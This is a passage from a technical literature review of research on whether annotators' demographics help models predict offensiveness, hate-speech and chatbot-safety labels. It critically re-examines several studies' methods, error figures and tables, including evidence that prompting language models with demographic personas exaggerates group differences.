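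*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) reports similar interactions in safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, each judged by 60 to 104 people. The effect of race on these ratings depended strongly on gender and also on how severe the content was. Wang and colleagues measured the share of variation explained by one attribute at a time, so their figures leave out such combinations.

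### Baseline, shift and residual

Wang and colleagues argue that researchers have underestimated demographics by judging models on individual labels. They split each label into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = c(x_i) + \delta(x_i, z_j) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is 1 if annotator $j$ calls text $x_i$ offensive and 0 otherwise. The baseline $c(x_i)$ is the proportion of a broad population who would call it offensive. The shift $\delta(x_i, z_j)$ is how far people with demographic profile $z_j$ differ from that baseline. The residual $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else about the individual's judgment.

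In the example above, the baseline of 0.415 plus the minority's shift of 0.135 gives 0.55. A member of the minority who calls the text offensive (label 1) has a residual of 0.45, and one who doesn't (label 0) has a residual of −0.55. Demographics can help a model predict the 0.55, but not which of these two members will call the text offensive.

Residuals partly cancel when we average over people. If they are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error in predicting the average label of $n$ annotators is

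$$\text{model error} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

For the minority in the example, a model that includes only the baseline has a model error of $0.135^2$, or about 0.018, and a model that also includes the shift has none. The residual variance is $0.55 \times 0.45$, or about 0.248.

| Members of the minority averaged | Squared error, baseline only | Squared error, baseline and shift | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
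| 1 | 0.266 | 0.248 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.025 | 42% |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.002 | 88% |

Knowing the shift reduces the error by the same 0.018 in every row. Averaging makes the reduction easier to see because it removes most of the other error.

Averaging suits a developer who wants to know a group's average opinion. But it removes everything particular to an individual as noise, including dissenting annotators' considered opinions as well as careless clicks, so it can't show whether a model represents those annotators.

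### Results for individuals, groups and populations

To test their argument, Wang and colleagues ran language models on texts from D3CODE, DICES and POPQUORN in three setups. In the first, the model received only the text. In the second, it also received the annotator's demographic profile, and in the third, it also had to reason about how that profile might affect the person's view of the text. In every setup, the model estimated the baseline and then predicted the annotator's label. In the two setups with profiles, it also predicted the direction of the shift. The team prompted nine models and trained four smaller ones.

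They then compared predictions with labels at three levels. At the individual level, they scored each prediction separately. At the group level, they averaged the predictions and the labels across all annotators from a group who had judged the same text, then compared the two averages. At the population level, they did the same for everyone who had judged the text. Xu and colleagues also report errors by group, but they calculated each individual's error before averaging, so individual variation doesn't cancel out in their results.

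The table gives averages over all datasets and models.

| Level and measure | Prompted: text only | Prompted: profile | Prompted: profile and reasoning | Trained: text only | Trained: profile | Trained: profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, balanced accuracy | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.565 |
| Individual, F1 | 0.410 | 0.414 | 0.426 | 0.357 | 0.355 | 0.351 |
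| Group, balanced accuracy | 0.630 | 0.636 | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.629 | 0.628 |
| Group, squared error | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Population, balanced accuracy | 0.673 | 0.680 | 0.690 | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.686 |
| Population, squared error | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

Profiles made almost no difference to balanced accuracy for individuals, which agrees with Orlikowski and colleagues' results. The only significant gain for individuals was in F1, which rose from 0.410 to 0.426 for prompted models that reasoned about the profile. Trained models did slightly worse with profiles than without them.

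At the group level, profiles reduced squared error by about 13% in prompted models and 10% in trained ones. When Wang and colleagues converted the averages back to "offensive" or "not offensive", the prompted models gained less than one point of balanced accuracy and the trained models gained none. Squared error fell most for the whole population. They conclude that profiles carry a real signal that individual variation had hidden.

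### Why the population gains are so large

Their formula doesn't explain this pattern. The term $\sigma^2/n$ is the same with or without profiles, so it cancels when we subtract one error from the other. Averaging can make a gain larger as a percentage, as in the worked example, but it shouldn't make the gain itself larger. Yet adding profiles to prompted models reduced squared error by 0.033 at the group level and by 0.059 at the population level.

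Better predictions of group shifts can't explain the population gain either. By definition, the shifts average out to about zero across the whole population, so a model could predict every group's shift perfectly and still estimate the population's overall view no better.

Much of the gain could come from how the team averaged yes-or-no predictions, a problem that may also have affected Orlikowski and colleagues' comparison on contested texts. A text-only model essentially predicts that either 0% or 100% of people object. If 40% actually object and the model predicts "no" for everyone, its squared error is 0.16. If a model with profiles predicts "yes" for 30% of the annotators, its squared error is 0.01, even if those annotators were chosen at random. The effect is weaker at the group level because fewer people contribute to each average, which fits the smaller gains there.

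Results in the paper's appendix support this explanation. Wang and colleagues also trained BERT classifiers on individual labels, with and without a written demographic description. When they averaged yes-or-no predictions, adding the description reduced the population error from 0.120 to 0.088. When they averaged the predicted probabilities instead, the error was 0.029 without the description and 0.030 with it. The apparent benefit of demographics disappeared once the text-only model's output reflected how divided people were.

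A shuffled control, which Wang and colleagues didn't run, would show how much of the language models' gains arise in the same way.

### A better estimate of the crowd

The language models also estimated the baseline directly, as a proportion between 0 and 1. These estimates avoid the problem with yes-or-no answers and also improved with profiles. After averaging over each text's annotators, squared error fell from 0.065 to about 0.050 in prompted models and from 0.045 to about 0.037 in trained ones. Wang and colleagues found this surprising, since what the crowd thinks shouldn't depend on which annotator the model is asked about.

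Profiles may help by prompting the models to account for differences between people. Without profiles, the models predicted that 37% of the texts would each draw objections from fewer than 10% of people. With profiles, that share fell to about 26%, closer to the true figure of 17%. The improvements were also larger for texts on which opinion was closely divided.

Averaging probably contributed as well. Before the team averaged the estimates for each text, profiles reduced the error in prompted models by only 0.006 to 0.008, about half as much as after averaging, and the reduction in squared error was not significant. Prompting a model with many different profiles produces varied estimates for the same text, and their average tends to be more accurate than any single one. Slightly reworded prompts without demographics might have had the same effect.

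A developer who only wants to know what share of people would object to a text doesn't seem to need annotators' demographics. The text-only models' direct estimates had errors of 0.065 and 0.045, while the best average of individual predictions from models with profiles had an error of 0.075. The text-only BERT classifier had the lowest error of all, at 0.029.

A model can also estimate the crowd more accurately without representing a minority better. In the worked example, a model that ignores the minority would predict that 40% of people object, when the true figure is 41.5%. Its squared error is 0.0002 for the population but 0.0225 for the minority, a hundred times larger. The population score would hardly change if the model learned what the minority thinks.

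The group-level results are more relevant, but they combine every group on every attribute, including men and White annotators. Wang and colleagues don't report results for single groups. The fall from 0.263 to 0.230 could reflect better predictions for minorities or for large groups, or just more varied answers within each group.

### Predicting which way a group departs from the crowd

The predicted shifts test more directly what the models have learned about groups. In one D3CODE example, the model predicts that most people would find a post about a historically sensitive topic inoffensive, but that an annotator from Japan would be more likely to object, and this annotator did object.

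Wang and colleagues checked whether such predictions were right more generally. Models that reasoned about the profile identified more accurately than the other versions which groups tended to be stricter or more lenient across a whole dataset. This is the best evidence in the study that the models use real information about groups. Models that were given the profile but not required to reason about it predicted no shift for the vast majority of annotators.

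The models did much worse at predicting how a group would react to a particular text. The team tested whether the models could predict the direction in which a group departed from its usual tendency on a text. Only the prompted models with reasoning did significantly better than chance, by less than four percentage points. A model needs this ability to recognize that a group usually more lenient than others will object to an attack on its own members.

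The team also tested whether the predicted shifts improved the final predictions. On POPQUORN, they replaced each shift with one predicted for a randomly chosen other text. Individual F1 rose in three of four cases, including from 0.458 to 0.500 for a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model that reasoned about the profile. Replacing the baseline estimate with one from another text lowered F1 in all four. The final predictions depended on a good estimate of the crowd, but the models' predictions of how the annotator would differ from it were often no more useful than shifts taken from random texts.

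The evidence on groups absent from the training data comes from a single model. Wang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on D3CODE, leaving out annotators who were from Brazil or Oceania, were aged 50 or older, had their gender recorded as "other", or belonged to one level of socioeconomic status. Balanced accuracy for individuals was 0.556 for the held-out groups and 0.546 for the others, both only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Squared error at the group level was higher for the held-out groups (0.310 compared with 0.255). The team concludes that the model can generalize to unseen groups, but they didn't test a text-only model on the same people, so the result doesn't show whether knowing their demographics helped.

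## Which data and model designs let demographic information help

Averaging explains some of the mixed findings on demographics, but teams that scored individual labels also got conflicting results. Orlikowski and colleagues found no improvement from group layers, while Zhang and Çöltekin reported a clear improvement. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) tested whether the choice of data and model could explain such differences.

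### The same dataset split 1,400 ways

Cai and Zafarani used the Measuring Hate Speech data, in which each comment is labeled hateful, not hateful or unclear. They randomly split the data into training and test sets 1,400 times, with no comment or annotator appearing in both sets. They then repeated this without the "unclear" label.

For every split they trained two small classifiers on individual labels. Both received the text as a list of numbers from Sentence-BERT, a language model that they left unchanged. One classifier also received the average of several learned embeddings, one for each of the annotator's attributes. The team compared the two by AUC, the ranking measure that Goyal and colleagues used, here multiplied by 100 so that guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking 100. The gain from demographics is

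$$\Delta\text{AUC} = \text{AUC}_{\text{text+demographics}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{text}}$$

This design avoids two problems that weakened earlier results. The text-only classifier was trained on the same individual labels as the classifier it was compared with, and neither was trained on any labels from the test annotators.

To measure disagreement about comment $i$, the team used normalized entropy,

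$$D_i = \frac{-\sum_c p_{i,c}\log p_{i,c}}{\log C}$$

where $p_{i,c}$ is the share of the comment's annotators who chose label $c$ and $C$ is the number of labels. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people divide evenly among all the labels. Two annotators who choose different labels out of three give 0.63. A comment with only one label always scores 0, although nobody had the chance to disagree about it.

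### Four conditions linked to larger gains

Demographic information tended to help more when annotators agreed about the training comments, when they disagreed about the test comments, when there was more training data, and when the training set contained the demographic combinations in the test set. The table gives the correlation of each property with the gain.

| Property of the split | Three labels | Two labels |
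|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement in training | −0.315 | −0.885 |
| Average disagreement in the test | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Number of comments in training | 0.244 | 0.702 |
| Number of labels in training | 0.201 | 0.526 |
| Test combinations also found in training | 0.156 | 0.081 |

Cai and Zafarani's explanation is that agreement in training gives the model more consistent examples of how demographics relate to labels. In testing, demographics can help only when annotators disagree, because the text alone is enough when they agree. Wang and colleagues also found larger improvements on texts that annotators disagreed on.

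With three labels, the correlations are modest. Training disagreement has the strongest correlation and alone accounts for about 10% of the variation in gains. A regression on training disagreement, test disagreement, the number of training labels and the number of shared combinations explains 19%, so most of the variation between splits remains unexplained.

The two-label results look stronger but need more care to interpret. The correlation of 0.702 for the number of training comments falls to 0.206 when calculated on ranks instead of raw values, so a few unusual splits probably produce much of it. The correlation of −0.885 for training disagreement survives the same check. But a correlation doesn't show how large the gains are, and they could all be tiny and still vary closely with disagreement.

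Test disagreement no longer mattered once the "unclear" label was removed. Much of the disagreement in this dataset is between "unclear" and one of the other two labels, so removing it left the median comment with only 7.7% of its original disagreement. Forcing annotators to choose between two labels may therefore remove the borderline judgments that demographics could have helped predict.

I wouldn't take the finding about training disagreement as a reason to drop contested comments from the training data, because those comments contain the dissent that annotator-aware models are supposed to preserve. Cai and Zafarani present their conditions as a way to diagnose a dataset and warn that the correlations don't establish causes.

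### From no gain to 1.28 points

The team chose two splits and tried two models on each. Average disagreement was 0.21 in the training data and 0.75 in the test data for split A, and 0.26 and 0.24 for split B. One model was the small classifier with the unchanged Sentence-BERT encoder. The other was BERTweet, which the team trained further on these data, placing the annotator's attributes before the text as special tokens.

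They also ran a shuffled control for each model.

| Split and model | Text only | Shuffled attributes | Real attributes | Gain over text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small classifier | 64.73 | 64.54 | 66.01 | +1.28 |
| A, BERTweet | 78.03 | 77.93 | 78.21 | +0.18 |
| B, small classifier | 92.26 | 91.91 | 92.25 | −0.01 |
| B, BERTweet | 90.41 | 90.09 | 90.40 | −0.01 |

The same dataset can therefore support the conclusion that demographics help or that they make no difference. The shuffled control suggests that the gain of 1.28 is real. Shuffled attributes made predictions slightly worse than text alone, so the extra input by itself didn't help. Real attributes beat shuffled ones in all four comparisons, by 0.28 to 1.47 points. Since the test annotators were new to the model, this is some of the best evidence so far that a model can learn a demographic pattern and apply it to people it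 hasn't seen.

Cai and Zafarani call the small classifier the more effective framework because it gained more from demographics. On split A, however, BERTweet scored 78.03 without demographics, twelve points above the small classifier with them. Switching to the better text model raised the score about ten times as much as adding the annotator's attributes did.

Split A is also an extreme case, because its test comments have almost three times the average disagreement of the training comments in the team's main experiments. A platform's ordinary traffic would look more like split B.

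### Adjusting only the uncertain predictions

If demographics help on contested texts and add noise elsewhere, a model could use them selectively. Cai and Zafarani built a model that starts from a text-only prediction and adds a demographic correction, which a gate can strengthen or weaken.

They first train a text-only model on individual labels, together with the overall distribution of labels for each comment, and then freeze it. A second, small network reads the text and the annotator's attributes and produces a correction $\mathbf{r}$. The gate $\alpha$ depends on the uncertainty $u$ of the text-only prediction:

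$$u = \frac{-\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log K}, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\left(\frac{u-\tau}{T}\right), \qquad \mathbf{z} = \mathbf{z}^{\text{text}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}$$

Here $p_k$ is the text-only probability of label $k$, $K$ is the number of labels, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The vectors $\mathbf{z}$ hold the scores that the model turns into probabilities. The gate is half open when the text-only model's uncertainty equals the threshold $\tau$, and a smaller $T$ makes the gate open more abruptly.

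With two labels, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and $T$ is 0.1, which are close to the values the team settled on. If the text-only model gives a comment a 0.55 probability of being hateful, the uncertainty is 0.993 and the gate is about 0.99, so almost the whole correction applies. If the probability is 0.98, the uncertainty is 0.141 and the gate is about 0.03, so the annotator's attributes barely affect the prediction.

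Suppose the correction for a certain annotator lowers the log-odds of "hateful" by 0.5. The probability of 0.55 drops to 0.43, which reverses the prediction, while the gate leaves 0.98 unchanged. Without the gate, 0.98 would only have dropped to 0.97. A moderate correction barely changes a confident prediction anyway, which may be why the gate made so little difference in practice. When the team removed it, AUC on the hate speech data rose from 87.39 to 87.50, while F1 fell from 77.31 to 76.92. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from keeping the correction separate from the text model.

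The gate could also work against small minorities, because the text-only model's uncertainty indicates an evenly split population reasonably well but a small dissenting group poorly. If a group makes up 5% of annotators, and everyone in it calls a comment hateful while nobody else does, a text-only model that has learned this perfectly predicts a probability of 0.05. With the same illustrative settings, the gate is then about 0.11, so the model applies only about a ninth of the correction. The correction could grow larger in training to compensate, but training also gives less weight to comments on which the gate is nearly closed.

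### Small gains for strangers, larger ones for familiar annotators

The team tested the full model on the two-label hate speech data and on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, which they also reduced to two labels. They built it on BERTweet and on ToxDect, a RoBERTa model for detecting toxic language. "Tokens" in the table means they put the attributes in front of the text, with no separate correction.

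| Data and text model | Text only | Tokens | Gated correction | Gain from gated correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, BERTweet | 87.07 | 87.22 | 87.39 | +0.32 |
| Hate speech, ToxDect | 86.86 | 86.75 | 87.02 | +0.16 |
| Offensiveness, BERTweet | 71.55 | 73.94 | 75.71 | +4.16 |
| Offensiveness, ToxDect | 71.68 | 71.46 | 73.73 | +2.05 |

(For the last row Cai and Zafarani print a gain of 2.27, which is the difference from the token version.)

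The gated correction beat the demographic tokens in every row, so it matters how a model receives demographic information. The gains on POPQUORN, the offensiveness data, are roughly ten times those on the hate speech data. According to the paper, POPQUORN has few comments, chosen partly because people disagreed about them, which puts a text-only model at a disadvantage.

The two tests also differ in whether the model had seen the annotators before. The hate speech test used 2,127 annotators who were new to the model, many more than in Orlikowski and colleagues' tests. For POPQUORN, the team held out comments but not people, and all of the test annotators had labels in the training data. Orlikowski and colleagues showed with the same ratings that a combination of attributes can identify a single person. Recognizing individuals may therefore explain part of the 4.16 gain on POPQUORN, but it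 can't explain the very small gain of 0.32 on the hate speech test.

Cai and Zafarani did compare annotator IDs with attributes, using another text model, DeBERTa. On POPQUORN, it scored 71.49 with IDs and 72.30 with attributes. If attributes only served to identify people, IDs should have worked at least as well. But this model probably learned little from its IDs, since it did no better with them than BERTweet did with text alone, while Orlikowski and colleagues got large improvements from IDs on the same ratings.

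A better test of whether the correction uses real information compares the model's predictions for pairs of annotators who gave the same comment opposite labels. The model passes if it assigns the higher probability of "hateful" to the annotator who chose that label. The gated model passed more often with real attributes than with shuffled ones. Its gains were mostly on contested comments and on those where the text-only model was unsure. The correction sometimes made predictions worse on comments that everyone agreed about.

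None of these results are broken down by demographic group. A gain of 0.32 over the whole test could hide a large improvement or a loss for a few small groups.

### Sending annotators to different experts

Xu and colleagues built demographics into the structure of their model, DEM-MoE. It is a mixture of experts, a set of small networks with a router that chooses which of them handle each prediction. The router receives one long list $\mathbf{x}$, made up of the text embedding, an embedding for the individual annotator and embeddings for that person's attributes. It works in three steps:

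1. It gives every expert a probability, $\mathbf{p} = \text{softmax}(W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$.
2. It keeps the two or three experts with the highest probabilities and ignores the rest.
3. It adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities, $\mathbf{h} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} p_j f_j(\mathbf{x})$, and a final layer turns $\mathbf{h}$ into a rating.

The idea is that people from similar groups may judge texts in similar ways, so one of the model's experts can specialize in their judgments without larger groups outweighing them. In the toxicity data, one expert handled many of the predictions for African American and conservative annotators. This is only weak evidence that these groups rate differently, because training includes a term meant to make the router treat groups differently.

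Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with several models, including one that uses text and annotator embeddings but no demographics. The original jury learning study lacked this ID-only comparison. DEM-MoE beat both this model and jury learning on the toxicity data. On POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, it had the lowest error when the team averaged by any attribute except race. On the chatbot safety ratings, a fine-tuned Llama model did better.

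However, DEM-MoE's whole architecture differs from the ID-only model's, so its advantage might come from having several experts rather than from using demographic information. Separating the two explanations would have required running DEM-MoE with shuffled demographic attributes or none.

The scores also don't show how well the model predicts a particular minority's ratings, because Xu and colleagues report one average per attribute, such as race, and not one per group, such as Black annotators. These averages do seem to count small groups as much as large ones. The fine-tuned Llama model's error on offensiveness was 0.57 averaged by race and 0.76 averaged by age, a difference that would be very unlikely if every rating in the same test set counted equally.

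For unseen annotators, DEM-MoE roughly matched or outperformed jury learning and a text-only model, depending on the dataset. On the toxicity data, where most test annotators were new, it performed about as well as the others. In this comparison, the team averaged the predictions for each text before measuring the error, so the results provide little evidence of how well the models predict individual dissenters' ratings.

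### Learning which attributes matter

*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) presents DiADEM, a model that learns how much each annotator attribute should count. It turns each attribute into its own list of numbers and scales that list by a learned weight. If gender doesn't help to predict labels, its weight can shrink. The model then combines the annotator's numbers with those for the text, partly by multiplying them, so the same attribute can have a different effect on different texts. Training penalizes the model separately for predicting the wrong label and for misjudging how much annotators disagree about a text.

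DiADEM's predicted disagreement on the DICES chatbot conversations had a correlation of 0.75 with the actual disagreement. DiADEM did substantially better than prompted language models and other neural models on both DICES and VOICED, a dataset about political offense. It gave race and age the largest weights on both datasets.

A correlation of 0.75 means the model is good at distinguishing divisive conversations from uncontroversial ones. It could do that without correctly predicting which annotators object, so the figure is not evidence that it represents Black or older annotators correctly. The importance weights are also ambiguous, because a large weight for race could reflect shared views or could mean that race helps the model distinguish individuals. In DICES-350, 123 annotators fall into 48 combinations of race, gender, age and education, an average of fewer than three people each.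 Race and age may also be the largest of several small influences, since Wang and colleagues found that no single attribute explained more than 1.7% of the within-item variation in DICES.

Weerasooriya, Ororbia and colleagues designed DisCo, one of the older models in the comparison, to predict the whole distribution of labels that a population would give (*Disagreement Matters*). On VOICED, DiADEM had higher accuracy than DisCo (80.0% vs. 78.4%) but lower macro-F1 (55.7 vs. 57.3), according to *Toxicity Classification on VOICED item-level (binary)*, a page on the benchmark-results website Wizwand. DiADEM was right more often but seems to have done worse on the rarer label. These scores use one label per text, so they don't measure how well either model predicts particular annotators' labels.

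### Pairing the annotator's group with the target's

DEM-MoE and DiADEM take the annotator's demographics as input but must infer from the text which group it attacks. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) introduces SAJ-MTL, which is given the targeted group as well. The model can therefore learn that Black annotators judge comments about Black people differently from comments about Asian people.

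The obvious design would give every pair of annotator group and target group its own output layer. Ten groups on each side would need 100 layers, and some pairs would have almost no data. SAJ-MTL has one layer for each annotator group and one for each target group, which makes 20. If $h(x)$ is the list of numbers for the text, $e_a$ and $e_t$ are learned embeddings for the two groups, and $W_a$ and $W_t$ are learned weights, the model computes

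$$z = h(x) + W_a e_a + W_t e_t, \qquad \text{scores} = g_a(z) + g_t(z)$$

where $g_a$ and $g_t$ are the two output layers. The layer for Black annotators receives information about the target through $z$, so it can respond differently to different targets without a separate layer for each.

A user of the model then chooses a weight $\pi(a,t)$ for how much annotator group $a$'s predictions count for a text about group $t$. The weights for each target add up to 1. In their experiments, Gupta and colleagues gave all the weight to the target's own group.

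They used only race and compared SAJ-MTL with two baselines. CondMTL has an output layer for each target group but uses no information about the annotator. TextAug adds the groups to the text, a simplified form of Fleisig and colleagues' approach. On the Measuring Hate Speech data, SAJ-MTL reached a macro-F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.55 for TextAug and 0.49 for CondMTL. The next table shows recall, the share of hateful posts that each model detected.

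| Group | CondMTL | TextAug | SAJ-MTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Black | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Latino | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| White | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Largest gap | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Recall rose for every group, and the largest gap shrank because Black annotators, whose recall was already the highest, gained the least. Compared with TextAug, White annotators gained 0.16 and Black annotators 0.06. Asian and Latino annotators also gained a lot, so some minorities benefited, but the gap that shrank had not favored White annotators.

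Human annotators had marked which group each post targeted. When SAJ-MTL used a program's predictions of the target instead, its macro-F1 fell to 0.59, still above TextAug's 0.49. SAJ-MTL also scored highest on the toxicity data from Kumar and colleagues, which has no human labels for the target.

Gupta and colleagues trained one version of SAJ-MTL on every individual label and another on each group's majority label. They expected the individual labels to help, because people within a group disagree. But macro-F1 differed by only 0.01 (0.65 compared with 0.64), no more than the usual variation between runs. This measure can't show what happens to people who disagree with their own group, because SAJ-MTL gives everyone in a group the same prediction for a text.

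Gupta and colleagues didn't compare SAJ-MTL with an ID-only model, but that comparison is less necessary here because the model can't memorize individuals through their race when there are only four racial groups in a pool of thousands. They also didn't compare it with a version in which the annotators' groups were shuffled at random. That control would still be useful, since the architecture might beat the baselines for reasons unrelated to race.

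### Groups too rare to learn from

SAJ-MTL covers only four of the seven racial groups in the hate speech data. Gupta and colleagues left out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander annotators because some pairs of annotator and target group had very few examples. They therefore didn't test the model on the smallest minorities, even though they designed it to cope with sparse data and would have needed only 14 output layers to include all seven groups.

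Cai and Zafarani's condition about demographic combinations creates the same difficulty. If a model does best on combinations it has already seen, it favors people who resemble many others in the pool. Xu and colleagues count 177 combinations of gender, race, age, occupation and education among the 262 annotators of POPQUORN's offensiveness data, so at least 92 annotators must have a combination that nobody else shares. If a researcher holds out one of these annotators for testing, nobody with the same combination remains in the training data.

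A model can still learn about an older Native American woman from other Native Americans, other older people and other women. This may be why the number of shared combinations correlated most weakly with the gain in the three-label task. But Cai and Zafarani's correlations are based on averages over everyone in the test, most of whom belong to larger groups. The condition could matter a great deal for someone with a rare combination and barely affect the average.

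Xu and colleagues say that DEM-MoE needs enough labels for each demographic profile, but they report a correlation of 0.40 between a group's error and its number of labels. Taken literally, this means that groups with more labels tended to have larger errors, the opposite of what they argue.

They also tried to fill the gaps with synthetic annotations, which they made by telling a language model to rate as a person with certain demographics would. On three of five datasets, the best of four models, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, came closer to the real ratings than always guessing the dataset's average. Its MAE on the toxicity data was 0.93, compared with 1.05 for guessing the average. Guessing the average was better on politeness and on patients' views of doctors' communication.

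The team then added synthetic ratings to DEM-MoE's training data. One version gave a synthetic rating more weight if it was close to human ratings, if the model had been accurate for similar people, and if those people were rare in the data. This helps a small group only if the synthetic ratings are right. If the language model's ratings reflect a stereotype of the group, the extra weight amplifies it, and the mistake is hard to detect because there are few real ratings from the group.

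Synthetic ratings reduced error on offensiveness and chatbot safety, but brought little or no benefit on politeness and none on doctors' communication. On offensiveness and safety, ratings from randomly chosen profiles helped more than ratings from profiles selected to add diverse views. The extra ratings may have helped more by giving the model more data than by supplying perspectives it lacked.

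The synthetic profiles used only combinations already in the real data, so the method could add ratings for a rare combination but not introduce a missing one. Xu and colleagues advise against replacing human judgments with synthetic annotations, particularly on subjects like medical care, where people's ratings may draw on their own experience of discrimination.

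## Prompting language models to judge as members of a demographic group

Developers can also use synthetic ratings directly, without training another model on them as Xu and colleagues did. Prompting a language model for ratings requires no labels from annotators, so developers are most tempted to do it for the groups that have labeled the least.

Tests from 2023 and 2024 gave mixed results that often depended on the wording of the prompt, and researchers usually reported one average effect per model. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) looked at each group separately and found that giving models a demographic profile often made them worse at matching the judgments of the people it described, most of all for Black women.

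### Comparing a model with a whole group

The team tested 23 open-weight models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. The models rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets, all from the collection Orlikowski and colleagues had used to train their model. Each model judged every text without a profile, and again with the same prompt plus a line stating one or two attributes, such as race and age.

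Occhipinti and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the five possible ratings. A model could therefore express divided opinion even without a profile, which it could not do in the yes-or-no predictions that Wang and colleagues averaged. The team then measured how far these probabilities were from the ratings that the group had actually given. If $P_k$ is the predicted share of ratings at or below $k$, and $Q_k$ the actual share, the similarity score is

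$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} |P_k - Q_k|$$

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the prediction and the group are at opposite ends of the scale.

One of the Reddit comments attacks old religious men for telling women what they can do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated its offensiveness, two chose 1 (not offensive at all), one chose 3 and one chose 5. The table compares their ratings with the predictions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

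| Share of ratings | 1 | 2 or lower | 3 or lower | 4 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Model with the profile of a woman | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Model without a profile | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

With the profile, the differences from the women's row are 0.34, 0.47, 0.24 and 0.25. They add up to 1.30, so the score is 1 − 1.30/4, or about 0.67. Without the profile, the differences add up to 1.45 and the score is about 0.64. The profile raised the score by about 0.04.

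The profile made the match worse by another measure, the average rating. The women averaged 2.5, while the model averaged 3.5 without the profile and 1.2 with it.

Four annotators are also too few for a reliable comparison. If one of the two women who chose 1 had chosen 2, the score would be 0.61 with the profile and 0.70 without it, and the profile would appear to make the model's judgments worse.

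Many texts have a rating from only one Black or Asian annotator, and on these an overconfident model can score higher than an accurate one. Suppose 60% of Black annotators would rate a comment 1 and 40% would rate it 3, but only one of them rated it. On average, a model that predicts exactly these shares scores 0.76, while a model that assigns 100% to a rating of 1 scores 0.80.

Averaging over 1,500 comments removes some of this noise. As a check, the team also counted how often the model's most probable rating matched the group's most common one. The effect of a profile was in the same direction on this measure for 14 of the 16 groups.

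### Whose ratings the models match without a profile

Across the three tasks, models without a profile matched White and college-educated annotators best, though people sometimes treat such models as neutral annotators. In instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests as a chatbot does, the average score was 0.047 higher for White annotators than for Black annotators. The gap was 0.089 in base models, which have only learned to continue text.

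Much of the gap between how well models match White and Black annotators comes from the data. More White people than Black people rated each text, and several ratings are easier to match than one because they spread over the scale. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, the gaps shrank in both instruction-tuned and base models. Every instruction-tuned model still matched White annotators better, but some base models no longer did.

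The pattern is also weaker on offensiveness, the one task about harm, than the overall averages suggest. On this task, the gap between how well instruction-tuned models matched White and Black annotators was only 0.023, and three of the 12 models didn't match White annotators more closely. Nine of the 12 best matched people with no more than a high school education, so the closer match with college-educated annotators did not hold. The models matched men and women about equally well.

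### Who lost from a profile

Averaged over all groups and tasks, a profile made almost no difference to instruction-tuned models. It improved five of them, left two unchanged and made five worse. The average hides large differences between groups, particularly on offensiveness:

| Profile | Change in score on offensiveness |
|---|---|
| Black | −0.074 |
| Asian | −0.035 |
| Woman | −0.035 |
| Black woman | −0.087 |

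A change of −0.074 means the predicted ratings were on average 0.3 points further from the actual ratings on the five-point scale. Instructing a model to answer as a Black person made it predict Black annotators' ratings less accurately.

On intimacy, only the profile of a Black person reliably made models match annotators less well. On politeness, profiles didn't worsen the match for any minority group. Larger models matched annotators better overall, but profiles didn't help them more than they helped smaller models.

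Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles help majority groups and hurt minority groups, which slightly oversimplifies the results. Profiles did hurt women and Black annotators in these data, but women gave about half of the ratings. Profiles also hurt people with graduate degrees and helped people with only a high school education. Neither a group's size nor its social position alone explains these losses.

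The gains were also less robust than the losses. The team repeated the test with an interview-style prompt, in which the model describes itself in the first person. With that wording, profiles made instruction-tuned models worse for all 16 groups, including White annotators and men.

The team left out some of the smallest minorities (non-binary annotators, Hispanic annotators and people who had not finished high school) because too few of them had rated the texts.

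### Exaggeration and a bad starting point

To find out why profiles made results worse, the team compared how far each group's average rating was from the overall average with how far the profile moved the model's average. They rescaled ratings to run from 0 to 1, so 0.25 corresponds to one point on the original scale. The table gives the figures for offensiveness.

| Group | Actual difference from everyone | Shift in instruction-tuned models | Shift in base models |
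|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |

Black annotators rated comments 0.052 higher than average, but prompting instruction-tuned models with that demographic profile raised their ratings by 0.080, about 50% more than the actual difference. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet prompting with their profile still raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as the models stereotyping women and Black people as more easily offended than they are.

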